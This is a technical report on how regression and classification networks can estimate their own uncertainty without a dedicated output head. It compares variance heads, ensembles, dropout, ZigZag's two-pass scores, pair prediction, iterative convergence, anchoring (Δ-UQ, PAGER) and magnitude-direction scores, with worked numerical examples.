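# Calibration and anomaly rejection in networks that report their own uncertainty without an extra output head

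## How a neural network can report uncertainty without a separate output for it

A regression network is a neural network trained to predict numbers, usually by minimising the squared or absolute difference between its outputs and the target values. A car maker might use one to estimate aerodynamic drag, which *ZigZag* (Durasov, Dorndorf and colleagues, 2022) uses as a test case. The network takes the three-dimensional shape of a car body and returns only a drag coefficient, such as 0.31. An engineer cannot tell from that number whether the shape resembles hundreds of bodies in the training data or is a three-wheeler unlike any of them, and so cannot tell whether to expect an error in the third decimal place or the first.

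The most direct way to put an error bar on a network's output is to add an uncertainty head, which is an extra output or a few extra layers used only to predict the uncertainty of the main output. Other designs instead compute a score from the ordinary outputs of a single network, without labels or a second model at test time. This score is a self-reported uncertainty. The approach extends to classifiers trained by regression to match a label vector that has a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere.

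### Kinds of uncertainty, and what a score has to do

Two measurements of the same car body in the same wind tunnel will differ slightly because of noise. Uncertainty from this noise is aleatoric, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. A network trained only on saloons, for example, has high epistemic uncertainty when the input is a van. Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, list five sources of uncertainty in a network's predictions. Only measurement error and noise is aleatoric. The other four are epistemic: changing conditions in the world, a poor choice of network structure, randomness in training, and inputs from outside the task.

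The line between the two depends on the model. If drag readings vary with air temperature, for example, that variation is noise unless the network receives the temperature as an input and can learn its effect. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

Epistemic uncertainty is most dangerous when an input is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the training data. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of a bird. The network is unlikely to output 50% cat and 50% dog, because the bird's features may fit "cat" badly and "dog" even worse, in which case it assigns most of the probability to cat. A plain regression network gives even less indication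 of uncertainty, because it outputs a single value, such as a drag coefficient, with no probabilities to inspect.

Researchers want three different things from an uncertainty score. Calibration means that the stated uncertainty matches the observed error. If every prediction carries a 95% interval, for example, 95% of the true values should fall inside their intervals, and the share that does is called the coverage. Error ranking requires only that the score order the predictions from smallest to largest error, whatever its units. Anomaly rejection means refusing a prediction, or handing it to a person, when the score exceeds a threshold, to catch out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

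A score can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If the reported uncertainty were always ten times the actual error, it would rank the predictions perfectly but be badly calibrated. If every prediction had the same interval, just wide enough to hold 95% of the errors, the coverage would be exact but there would be no ranking. Correct ranking with the wrong scale also occurs in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) found that the variances predicted by networks with a variance output often shrank almost to zero but stayed in the right order. Multiplying them by one constant, fitted on held-out data, corrected their scale.

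Such a correction does little for rejection, because the inputs to be rejected are missing from the held-out data too. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that rescaling a model's confidence after training improves calibration on familiar data but can still leave the model confidently wrong when the data change. Rejection also requires a threshold. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, suggest using the application's own error tolerance where it has one, and otherwise a high quantile of the scores on validation data, such as the 95th or 99th percentile. A threshold at the 95th percentile rejects about one in twenty ordinary predictions, but the choice of percentile does not determine how many OOD inputs are caught. AUROC, a common measure of how well the scores detect OOD inputs, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly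 chosen OOD input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, and 0.5 is chance.

### The variance head and its training problems

Nix and Weigend proposed the standard uncertainty head in 1994. The network has two outputs, a prediction μ and a variance σ², and both depend on the input. Statisticians call noise that varies with the input heteroscedastic (some spell it with a k), hence the titles of most papers on the subject. Training assumes that the target y follows a Gaussian distribution with this mean and variance, and minimises the negative log-likelihood, which for one data point, constants aside, is

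(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term penalizes an error less when the variance is large, and the second penalizes a large variance. For a fixed μ, the loss's derivative with respect to σ² is zero when σ² equals the squared error (y − μ)², so the variance output learns the typical squared error for each kind of input without uncertainty labels.

The trouble lies in the other derivative. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, start from the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction:

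∂L/∂μ = (μ − y)/σ²

Under squared-error training, the gradient is μ − y, so points with larger errors have more influence on the network. The Gaussian loss divides this gradient by σ², which reverses the effect when the predicted variance equals the squared error at each point. For example, two points with errors of 0.1 and 1 would have variances of 0.01 and 1, giving gradients of 0.1/0.01 = 10 and 1/1 = 1. The badly fitted point then has a tenth of the other's influence, whereas squared-error training would give it ten times as much. The imbalance grows during training because the well-fitted region improves, its variance falls, and its weight rises again.

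Seitzer and colleagues showed the effect on an easy curve, 0.4 sin(2πx) with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Squared-error training reached the best fit in 10⁵ updates, while training with the Gaussian loss still fit poorly after 10⁷. The network first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance wide enough to cover the waves. The errors above and below the line balanced, so further updates barely changed the fit. Once one part of the curve began to fit, the rest had less weight in training, until training in effect sampled a point from the badly fitted region with a probability of about 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻³.

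Down-weighting is appropriate for noisy points, but the Gaussian loss had nearly dropped points that were only hard to predict. In a simulated task of predicting how an object moves when an agent acts on it, these were the most important points because they captured the physical interactions.

The remedy in the same paper, β-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by σ^(2β) and treats that factor as a constant when differentiating, which turns the gradient into (μ − y)/σ^(2−2β). Setting β to 0 gives the Gaussian loss, and setting it to 1 gives the squared-error gradient for the prediction; the recommended starting value is 0.5. On the object task, this cut the root mean squared error from 0.0192 to 0.0064. Training with a variance head still reduced accuracy on some datasets, however. Plain squared-error training, which yields no uncertainty estimate, had the lowest error or a statistical tie for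 it on all twelve standard tabular datasets tested, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the unmodified Gaussian loss. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks*, also identify the same gradient scaling as a cause of poor mean fits.

This optimisation difficulty is one of four problems that Jordahn and colleagues listed in March 2026, in a paper then titled *Practical Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*. Another is variance overfitting. A large network can fit every training point exactly, including the noise. The errors then go to zero, which leaves 1/(2σ²) as the gradient for the variance. This is always positive and grows as σ² shrinks, so training drives the variance towards zero at an accelerating rate. On new data the errors are not zero, so the intervals are far too narrow. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic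 Regression* (2023) also describes the opposite extreme. With a tiny amount of regularisation on the mean, training can settle on a flat, constant prediction, and the variance output then models all the structure in the data as noise.

Another problem is representation collapse, in which the last layers keep only what helps to predict the mean. Jordahn and colleagues illustrate it with a target whose mean depends on one input, x₁, and whose noise depends on another, x₂. Layers trained for the mean can discard x₂, and a variance output that reads the last layer then lacks the information it needs. The remaining problem is that most of the proposed fixes add settings that need tuning or alter the training run, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. The group judged it infeasible to retrain two chemistry models, trained on 100 million molecules, with a variance head.

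The optimisation difficulty is the least settled of the four. Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see it in their experiments on molecules, face images and tabular data. Existing methods predicted well there if training ran until the mean converged, and the group suspects that a common mistake is to stop early, when the validation likelihood looks best. Early stopping cannot explain the poor fit to the sine curve, where ten million updates were not enough. The difficulty probably occurs only in some settings. Variance collapse did appear in the group's experiments whenever the networks had no held-out data to correct the scale.

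### Ensembles and dropout

Even a well-behaved variance head captures only part of the uncertainty. Training fits it to errors on the training data, but the loss does not constrain its output for a car body unlike any in that data.

Deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, address the epistemic part. An engineer trains M networks separately from different random starting weights, each with its own mean μₘ and variance σₘ². The ensemble predicts the average mean μ̄, and its total variance has two terms:

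σ²(total) = (1/M) Σ σₘ² + (1/M) Σ (μₘ − μ̄)²

In a deep ensemble, the average of the members' predicted variances estimates the noise, and the spread of their predicted means estimates the epistemic uncertainty. The means should agree where the training data determine the answer, but can differ elsewhere. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but note that their lead narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated. An ensemble of M networks needs M times the computation, memory and storage of one network, and five is a common choice for M. Each member also still has a variance head to train.

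Monte Carlo dropout (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) gets disagreeing predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the hidden units at each step to reduce overfitting. If it is left on at test time, each pass through the network gives a slightly different output, and the variance over T passes is the uncertainty estimate. Training needs no extra computation, but every prediction takes T passes. The dropout rate sets both the strength of the regularisation and the size of the uncertainty, which makes calibration awkward, and Gillis and Trappenberg report that the method tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty far from the training data. The extra computation does not guarantee an accurate variance either. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* cites a finding by Skafte and colleagues that Monte Carlo and ensemble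 approaches can both underestimate the true variance.

Safety-critical systems need an uncertainty estimate so that they can discard a doubtful prediction or refer it to a human expert. The estimate has to arrive in time to be useful, and Durasov and colleagues give robot control as an example where there is no time for many passes through a network. Researchers are therefore interested in getting an estimate from one network with little computation.

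### What "without an extra head" covers

In the strict sense, a network reports uncertainty without a separate output if it keeps its single, unchanged output. The network of Durasov and colleagues still returns only a drag coefficient, but its input has one extra slot. The network runs a second time with its first answer in that slot, and the distance between the two answers is the uncertainty score.

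In the loose sense, a network has no extra head if its outputs together make up the prediction and none is trained as an uncertainty, even if it has more outputs than a plain network. Choi and colleagues have the network predict a magnitude and a direction. The true direction always has length one, so they measure uncertainty by how far the predicted direction's length is from one. A single number has no useful direction, so they enter it twice, as (y, y), which gives the network three outputs instead of one.

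A practical boundary is whether any term of the loss fits the score to the size of the error. A variance head is trained with such a term, since its loss is lowest when σ² matches the squared error. The two-pass distance has no such term, although the loss of Choi and colleagues does penalise directions whose length departs from one. That penalty only pushes the score down during training and never raises it to match an error. Evidential regression, in which the network outputs the parameters of a distribution over its own predictions, falls outside even the loose sense, because some of its outputs exist to express uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra head, but it relies on repeated random sampling.

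| Method | Networks trained | Passes per prediction | Outputs trained as an uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 1 | 1 | σ² |
| Deep ensemble | M, often 5 | M | σ² in each member |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | T | none needed |
| Two-pass comparison | 1 | 2 | none |
| Magnitude and direction | 1 | 1 | none |

Without a variance output, the gradient is not divided by σ², so hard points keep their weight in training. However, this also removes the only term that ties the uncertainty score to the size of the error. A variance head is trained to predict the squared error, though it may do so poorly. Because the distance between two passes is not trained this way, only a comparison with real errors can establish whether it is calibrated.

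## Uncertainty from comparing two passes of one network

ZigZag, the two-pass method of Durasov and colleagues, changes only the first layer of a network. That layer takes the input x and a second argument with one slot for each output.

Write M(x, a) for the output when the second argument is a. During training, the network receives each example in two forms, once with a blank (zero) in the extra slot and once with the correct answer y. It has to return y both times, so the loss is

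L(M(x, 0), y) + L(M(x, y), y)

where L is an ordinary loss such as the squared error. The first term trains a normal predictor. The second looks pointless, since the network only has to return an answer it has just received, but it prepares the network for the second pass at test time. The correct answer is then unknown, and the first prediction takes its place:

y₀ = M(x, 0)

y₁ = M(x, y₀)

u = ‖y₀ − y₁‖

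The prediction is y₀ and the uncertainty score is u, the distance between the two outputs. For example, a network might predict a drag coefficient of 0.310 for a familiar saloon and return 0.311 on the second pass, a score of 0.001. For a three-wheeler, it might predict 0.42 and then return 0.36, a score of 0.06. The two passes must run in sequence because the second uses the result of the first.

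### The analogy with autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, usually after passing it through a narrow layer. It tends to reproduce familiar data well and other data badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar input. Durasov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the second pass. In training, the network learned to return y when given an input x and its correct answer y. If x is familiar and y₀ is nearly right, the pair (x, y₀) resembles the training pairs, and the network should return something close to y₀. If x is unfamiliar, or y₀ is wrong for x, the pair does not resemble the training pairs, so the output is unpredictable and will probably differ from y₀. On this account, the score reflects epistemic uncertainty when x is unfamiliar and aleatoric uncertainty when noise in the data makes y₀ wrong.

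The analogy leaves out what stops an autoencoder from copying its input. An ordinary autoencoder has a layer too narrow to carry the whole input. A denoising autoencoder has to return the clean version of a corrupted input, so a copy would keep the corruption. ZigZag has neither obstacle, because its second argument can be a single number, which any hidden layer can carry, and in training that number is either blank or correct.

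### The copying problem

A network can therefore minimise the second loss term by copying its second argument to the output whenever the slot is not blank:

M(x, 0) = f(x), and M(x, a) = a for every other a

The second term is then zero, its minimum, and f can still be the best predictor the network can learn. At test time y₁ = M(x, y₀) = y₀, so the score is zero for every input, including the three-wheeler. Training can therefore reach the lowest loss the network can achieve and still produce a useless uncertainty estimate.

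This is derived from the loss and is not a published finding. Durasov and colleagues do not address it in the paper or its appendix, which includes an autoencoder baseline but does not discuss copying. In the closest published remark, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) write in the related-work section of *Experts Don't Cheat* that ZigZag relies on "inductive biases of the predictor rather than calibration". Inductive biases are the tendencies of an architecture and a training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

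If every x has exactly one correct y, a network can also get a score of zero by ignoring the second argument and returning f(x) on both passes. Noise in y favours copying instead. Suppose drag measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the best possible first pass has an expected squared error of 0.0001. Ignoring the second argument adds another 0.0001 to the second term of the loss, while copying it adds nothing. More noise therefore favours copying more strongly, although noisy inputs should get a high aleatoric score. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, M(x, y) = y would hold for every value the noise can produce. For bell-shaped noise, those values include the average, which the first pass predicts, so the score would be zero on familiar inputs however noisy they were. This fits the view of Johnson and colleagues that ZigZag treats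 the output as deterministic, and it counts against the claim that the score captures noise.

A simplified network shows where a useful signal could come from. Suppose the second pass returns a weighted mixture of its second argument and a fresh estimate h(x):

M(x, a) = w·a + (1 − w)·h(x)

Putting y₀ in the slot gives a score of

u = (1 − w)·|h(x) − y₀|

The score is the disagreement between two estimates, multiplied by 1 − w. Training makes the two estimates agree on familiar inputs but not elsewhere, so the network behaves like an ensemble of two members that share most of their weights. Copying is the case w = 1. The second loss term equals (1 − w)² times the mean squared error of h, so training pushes w towards 1, but less strongly as h becomes more accurate. If a network learns its task quickly, w may therefore stay well below 1.

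With w = 0.9, a first prediction of 0.31 and a fresh estimate of 0.35 give a score of 0.004, a tenth of the actual disagreement. Two networks with identical predictions but different values of w would report uncertainties on different scales. If w were the same for every input, this scaling would preserve the ranking of inputs but distort calibration.

Durasov and colleagues report uncertainty estimates on par with state-of-the-art methods, using less computation. A network that copied perfectly could not achieve this, so the networks they trained evidently do not, but another network might. A user could check a new network by putting deliberately wrong answers in the second slot. If the user enters 0.50 for an ordinary saloon and the network returns 0.50, it is copying.

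The choice of blank may also matter. Zero is ambiguous if it is also a possible target, as it is for a sine curve. *Source code for lightning_uq_box.uq_methods.zigzag*, from an open-source library of uncertainty methods, uses −100 by default, with advice to choose a value far from the training targets. Such a value removes the ambiguity but probably makes copying easier to learn, because the network no longer has to distinguish a blank of 0 from an answer of 0.01.

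For classifiers, the lightning-uq-box code puts the predicted class label in the second slot and averages the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities. Copying has a milder effect here. A network that perfectly copies that label to its output would give the predicted class a probability of 1 on the second pass. If the first pass gave that class a probability p, the score for C classes would be 2(1 − p)/C. This ranks inputs exactly as the first pass's confidence does, so the second pass adds nothing, and a cat-or-dog classifier's confident prediction on a bird would get a low uncertainty score.

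### Pair prediction: a second, independent answer

Johnson and colleagues also let a network see an answer before it predicts, but they have it predict a different answer. Their training data contain two independent answers for each input, such as two people's labels for the same photograph. The network predicts the first answer from the input, and the second from the input and the first answer. Copying is no longer the best strategy, because the two answers can differ by chance. The first answer helps the network predict the second only if it carries information about the input that the network has not learned. Johnson and colleagues call using this information cheating, by analogy with a student who copies only when they do not know the answer.

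The paper explains the idea with a coin, and numbers make the example concrete. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of coin, one with a heads probability of 0.9 and one with 0.1, and the network cannot tell them apart. Its forecast for the first toss is the average, 0.5. If that toss is heads, the coin is nine times as likely to be the first kind as the second, and the forecast for the next toss rises to

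0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The probability of two heads in a row is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. If the tosses were independent under the network's forecasts, it would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The difference, 0.16, is the covariance between the tosses. It is also the variance of the hidden heads probability, which is always 0.4 above or below the first forecast of 0.5 (0.4² = 0.16). For a coin known to be fair, the second forecast stays at 0.5 after a head, so the covariance is zero.

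ZigZag cannot distinguish a fair coin from a coin of an unknown kind. During training, its second pass receives the toss it has to predict, so the right output after heads is always heads for either coin. If the training data contain only one toss per coin, both cases produce half heads and half tails, so no loss computed on those tosses can distinguish them.

For an answer y to an input x, the general formula is

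V(y|x) = p(y|x) · [p(y|y, x) − p(y|x)]

where p(y|y, x) is the predicted probability that the second answer is y, given that the first was. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the network is calibrated at predicting pairs, the average of V equals the average squared gap between the predicted and the true probability. They also derive an interval, in which the gap is at least √(V/β) with a probability of at most β. When V is 0.0001, for example, the true probability lies within 0.045 of the prediction at least 95% of the time. For the unknown coins the same formula gives 1.79, which is no information, since two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

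The guarantee holds only on average over inputs from the training distribution, so it does not cover out-of-distribution inputs. It also assumes that the network is calibrated on pairs of answers, which training encourages but does not ensure. For yes-or-no answers, the paper removes this assumption by taking a held-out set of paired answers and multiplying the two errors in each pair, (y − p)(y′ − p). The noise in the two answers is independent, so it averages out and leaves the squared gap between the prediction and the true probability.

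The same algebra holds for measured numbers. Suppose a network predicts a drag of 0.31, the true value is 0.33, and two wind-tunnel runs give 0.332 and 0.327. The prediction differs from the runs by 0.022 and 0.017, and the product of these differences is 0.00037, close to the true squared error of 0.0004. One pair can be far off by chance, but the average over many pairs matches the true mean squared error. A single run per car is not enough to separate the tunnel's noise from the network's error.

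The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, each labeled by more than 50 people. The distribution of those labels serves as an estimate of the true probabilities. The network outputs a ten-by-ten table with a probability for every pair of labels, so one pass gives both the prediction and the predicted variance, V. In the better of two versions, V averaged 0.054 and the actual squared gap averaged 0.052. An ensemble of eight networks predicted a variance of 0.014, but its actual squared gap was 0.053.

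Johnson and colleagues then made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each image and adding classes. The ensemble's squared gap nearly tripled, to 0.148, but its reported variance stayed at 0.014 because its members all failed in the same way and so agreed. The pair predictor estimated its squared gap at 0.153, close to the actual 0.150. Both methods were 94.9% accurate on the original task. The simpler version, with an ordinary network inside, did worse and underestimated its squared gap on the original task by about a quarter (0.052 against 0.068).

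Calibration on pairs sometimes failed. Some networks overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, until the group added a penalty against them. In another experiment, a small language model trained from scratch answered questions about the digits of π and scored each answer twice, with and without a copy of the same answer in view. In a calibrated model, the ratio of the two probabilities should never exceed 1, but it reached about 10,000 in rare cases, mostly when the sampled answer was malformed and unlike anything in training. Because the score can be wrong on malformed text, it needs separate testing before it is used for anomaly rejection.

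A bigger practical obstacle is that most existing datasets have only one answer per input, although an engineer can repeat a wind-tunnel run to get a second. The method as published also predicts probabilities for a discrete set of answers. For real numbers, Johnson and colleagues cite a counterpart by Lahlou and colleagues (2021), in which a network estimates the noise by predicting the squared difference between two answers. That network has an output for uncertainty, so it is outside the scope of this report.

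### Convergence in networks that refine their answer

Some networks already feed their output back in as an input to improve it. Durasov, Oner and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Uncertainty Estimation in Iterative Neural Networks*, read the uncertainty from how quickly the answer settles. The network starts from a blank answer y₀ = 0 and computes

yᵢ = f(x, yᵢ₋₁)

for N steps, where N is the number of passes. The last output is the prediction, and the variance of y₁ to y_N is the uncertainty score. For an image, the network computes this variance at every pixel, and the average gives a score for the whole image. Training compares the output of every step with the correct answer.

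The autoencoder analogy fits this design better than it fits ZigZag. During training, the network receives its own imperfect answers and learns to correct them, much as a denoising autoencoder corrects corrupted inputs. Work on denoising autoencoders links the size of the correction to the slope of the log-probability of the data, so Durasov and colleagues interpret each step as a move toward higher log p(y|x). On a familiar input with little noise, the probability has a sharp peak and the answer reaches it quickly. Noise flattens the peak and slows the approach. On an OOD input there may be no clear peak, so the answers change erratically. A toy network trained on a noisy sine curve between x = 1 and x = 6 behaved this way, settling quickly at x = 2, where there was little noise, slowly at x = 5, where there was more, and slowly or erratically at x = −2 and x = 7.

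This design gives no special reward for copying the previous answer, since a copied wrong answer is still wrong. But the score provides a signal only while later steps can still improve the answer. If the first answer is already as good as the network can make it, later steps can repeat it without penalty, and the variance is then zero.

Variance is also an imperfect measure of how fast an answer converges. Suppose that an answer starts at zero and covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to its final value μ at each of three steps. A fraction of 1 gives zero variance, and a fraction of one half gives 0.024μ². But a fraction of one tenth gives only 0.005μ², because the answer has hardly moved. Very slow convergence can therefore look more certain than moderate convergence. Variance also scales with μ², so large answers get larger scores than small ones that converge at the same speed.

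The main application was finding roads in aerial images. The group converted a U-Net, a standard network that maps one image to another, into an iterative network with three steps. Training took 2.8 times as long as for a single U-Net, and prediction took 2.7 times as long. An ensemble of five took five times as long for both. The refinement also improved the maps. On RoadTracer, a set of satellite images from forty cities, the iterative network scored 77.2 for how well its maps preserved route lengths, compared with 65.0 for the plain U-Net and 68.8 for the ensemble.

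For the OOD test, Durasov and colleagues used the network trained on RoadTracer and treated images from another collection, Massachusetts, as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.671 for the iterative network, 0.670 for the ensemble and 0.613 for Monte Carlo dropout. The iterative network matched the ensemble with about half the computation, but both performed weakly, giving a familiar image crop a higher uncertainty score than an unfamiliar one in about a third of comparisons. This may be partly because RoadTracer shows mainly city centres and Massachusetts includes both urban and rural neighbourhoods, so some of the "unfamiliar" crops may have resembled the training images.

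The scores were better for estimating error than for detecting the other collection. Their correlation with the actual error was 0.75 on RoadTracer, slightly below the ensemble's 0.79, and 0.87 on Massachusetts, above the ensemble's 0.76. The group also reports a lower expected calibration error, a measure of the gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, than the ensemble's on all four of its main datasets. The margin was large for roads (0.475 against 1.138 on RoadTracer) and tiny for cars (0.227 against 0.232). Several of these values exceed 1, the maximum on the usual scale, so they are useful mainly for comparing methods.

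On aerodynamic shapes, the out-of-distribution inputs were the 200 best-performing designs, which the group had kept out of training. The iterative network detected them with an AUROC of 0.87 for aerofoils and 0.86 for cars, compared with 0.88 and 0.90 for the ensemble. These designs are the ones engineers most want to find, so they can use a high uncertainty score to choose what to simulate next as well as to spot possible errors.

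### Anchoring: one input, several reference points

Another way to get different answers from one network is to represent the same input differently on each pass. In *Single Model Uncertainty Estimation via Stochastic Data Centering*, Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2022) do this with a method called Δ-UQ, which replaces an input x with the pair [c, x − c], where c is a reference point called an anchor. With an anchor at 2, the input 7 becomes [2, 5], and with an anchor at 6 it becomes [6, 1]. During training, each example gets a random training input as its anchor, and the network has to return the same y whatever the anchor. At test time, the network makes one prediction for each of several anchors. The mean of these predictions is the final prediction, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty. The group found that 10 to 20 anchors are typically enough, so the method needs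 10 to 20 passes.

The idea came from an observation about ensembles. The group trained several networks from the same starting weights, but shifted all of each network's inputs by a different constant. The shift does not change the task, but the trained networks' predictions still differed, mostly where training data were missing.

The explanation uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks mathematically. Such a network predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and for simple networks the comparison depends on the inner product of the two. Shifting the inputs changes this product. For example, points at 1 and 3 have an inner product of 3, but subtracting 2 from each moves them to −1 and 1, and the product becomes −1. Each shift therefore makes the network fill the gaps between data points slightly differently. If the comparison depended only on the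 distance between points, shifts would have no effect. Δ-UQ puts the shift into the input so that a single network can approximate the ensemble. With 20 training points and 20 anchors on a one-dimensional curve, the spread of its predictions closely matched that of 20 separately trained networks.

A problem similar to ZigZag's copying can also be derived from Δ-UQ's training objective. The first layer can add the anchor c to x − c, which recovers x and discards the anchor. The predictions are then the same for every anchor, so their spread is zero everywhere, and the loss does not increase. Thiagarajan and colleagues acknowledge a related trade-off, in which requiring consistent answers reduces the diversity of functions the network can represent. They find that enough diversity remains in practice, and report better results than many current methods on outlier rejection, calibration under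 distribution shift and the optimisation of unknown functions.

A later extension, *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2023), also uses the spread σ to correct the prediction μ, replacing it with μ(1 − σ). For a classifier, this lowers the confidence where the anchors disagree. The correction would make no sense for a drag coefficient, because uncertainty about the drag is no reason to predict a lower value.

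Different anchors can also give similar wrong predictions. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the curve x², lowered by 20 between x = 2.25 and x = 3.01. In part of the region without training points, the network's uncertainty was low even though its predictions were far from the true curve. Conversely, a network can extrapolate correctly despite a high uncertainty score.

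PAGER adds a check in which the test input x becomes the anchor and the network predicts the target of a training input r from the pair [x, r − x]. The correct target of r is known, so the error can be measured directly. The score is the largest error over a batch of training examples, for instance 100. This check needs labelled training data at test time, so PAGER's uncertainty is not strictly self-reported. It also adds about 100 passes to those of Δ-UQ, though they can run in parallel. A more elaborate version searches for the smallest change to x that makes the prediction for r correct, which requires a separately trained autoencoder and an optimisation for every test input.

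The framework sorts test inputs into four levels of risk according to both scores. Thiagarajan and colleagues tested it on four one-dimensional functions with 200 test points each, and measured the share of inputs in the two safest levels whose errors were among the largest fifth. On a product of three waves, this share fell from 11.8% with the anchor spread alone to 2.4% with the simpler reverse check added. On the broken x² curve, it fell only from 5.95% to 5.61%. False alarms fell on three of the functions but rose slightly on the product of waves, from 6.0% to 6.7%.

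In these tests, the boundaries between low, moderate and high uncertainty scores were the 25th and 75th percentiles of the test batch. A quarter of any batch is therefore rated highly uncertain, even if every car in it is an ordinary saloon. These ratings help an engineer decide which predictions to check first, but rejecting anomalies requires a threshold that does not depend on the batch.

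## Uncertainty read from the form of the prediction

ZigZag and Δ-UQ compare several answers from one network. Other designs change the form of the prediction so that the same outputs give both the answer and a measure of its uncertainty. The prediction can be a length and a direction, a curve of quantiles, or a histogram.

### Magnitude and direction

Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping (HCM), a method from Choi and colleagues, writes the target vector as y = R d, where R is its length and d is a unit vector giving its direction. For y = (3, 4), R is 5 and d is (0.6, 0.8). The network predicts R and d through two output branches and multiplies them to get the prediction, ŷ = R̂ d̂. A target of D numbers therefore needs D + 1 outputs, so HCM has no extra head only in a loose sense.

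The network can output a d̂ of any length, and a length other than one is an error that a user can see without knowing the answer. The uncertainty score is

u = R̂ · |‖d̂‖ − 1|

where the factor R̂ puts the score in the units of the target. With squared errors, the loss is

R²‖d̂ − d‖² + (R̂ − R)² + λ(‖d̂‖ − 1)²

The first term fits the direction. It is weighted by R² because the same error in direction moves a long vector further than a short one. The second term fits the magnitude, and the third penalises a d̂ whose length differs from one. The squared error of ŷ would also contain a product of the direction and magnitude errors, which Choi and colleagues leave out to make training more stable.

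They recommend starting with λ = 0, which removes the third term. The first term still pulls d̂ towards vectors of length one. λ = 0 gave the lowest or nearly the lowest validation error on most of the six tabular datasets they tested. On Kin8nm, one of the six, raising λ to 5 increased the mean absolute error from 0.066 to 1.38 because the penalty dominated training and the magnitude branch did not learn properly.

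### What the score implies about the error

Choi and colleagues prove that, under a condition on R̂, a high score implies a large error. The proof splits the error into a part from the direction and a part from the magnitude:

ŷ − y = R̂(d̂ − d) + (R̂ − R)d

The second part has length |R̂ − R|, because d has length one. It can cancel at most that much of the first part, so

‖ŷ − y‖ ≥ R̂‖d̂ − d‖ − |R̂ − R|

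The distance between two vectors is also at least the difference between their lengths, so R̂‖d̂ − d‖ is at least u. Writing ε for the ratio of the magnitude part to the direction part, |R̂ − R| / (R̂‖d̂ − d‖), gives the result:

‖ŷ − y‖ ≥ u(1 − ε)

Three possible predictions for y = (3, 4) show how much this guarantees.

| R̂ | d̂ | Prediction | Score u | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (0.5, 0.7) | (2.5, 3.5) | 0.699 | 0.707 |
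| 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | (4, 3) | 0 | 1.41 |
| 6.25 | (0.48, 0.64) | (3, 4) | 1.25 | 0 |

With d̂ = (0.5, 0.7), the score almost equals the error. With d̂ = (0.8, 0.6), the vector points in the wrong direction and the error is twice as large, but the score is zero because the vector's length is exactly one. A low score therefore does not guarantee a good prediction.

In the last row, a magnitude that is too large cancels a direction that is too short. The prediction is perfect even though the score is high, which is consistent with the theorem because ε is 1 and the bound is zero. Choi and colleagues write that an accurate prediction is mathematically unattainable when the score is large, but this holds only if R̂ is accurate. They observe that in trained networks the magnitude error is usually much smaller than the direction error. A user cannot confirm this for a new input, because computing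 ε requires the true answer.

### Why noise shortens the direction

A network trained with squared error learns the average target for each kind of input. If the targets are unit vectors pointing in different directions, their average has a length less than one. Suppose two measurements of the same object give (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their directions are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which average to (0.7, 0.7), with a length of 0.990.

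With R̂ = 5, the score is only 0.05, although the prediction (3.5, 3.5) is 0.707 away from each measurement, because the shortening grows with the square of the noise. For small noise of standard deviation σ around a true value g, u is approximately (D − 1)σ²/(2‖g‖). Doubling the noise therefore quadruples the score, while the same noise on a target twice as long gives half the score. Ranking predictions by u thus makes large outputs appear more certain than small outputs with the same noise.

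Choi and colleagues also define a noise estimate that corrects for this. When d̂ is shorter than one, it simplifies to

σ̂² = R̂²(1 − ‖d̂‖²)/(D − 1)

In the example, σ̂ is 5 × √0.02 = 0.707, which equals the actual error. According to a second proposition, σ̂² equals the true noise variance plus a remainder that is small when the noise is small compared with ‖g‖. The proof assumes independent Gaussian noise in each of the D coordinates. Noise along g changes only the length of the target, while noise in the D − 1 perpendicular directions turns it. This turning shortens the average direction, and dividing by D − 1 gives the noise per coordinate.

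Classification works the same way. A one-hot label always has length one, so R is 1 and all the uncertainty is in the direction. If half the training images of a certain kind are labeled cat and half dog, the best d̂ is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.707 and a score of 0.293. Choi and colleagues illustrated this with a small classifier trained on two interlocking crescents of points. The points with scores above 0.15 lay near the boundary where the classes overlap. For two outputs that sum to one, a score above 0.15 means that the network gives each class a probability between about 17% and 83%.

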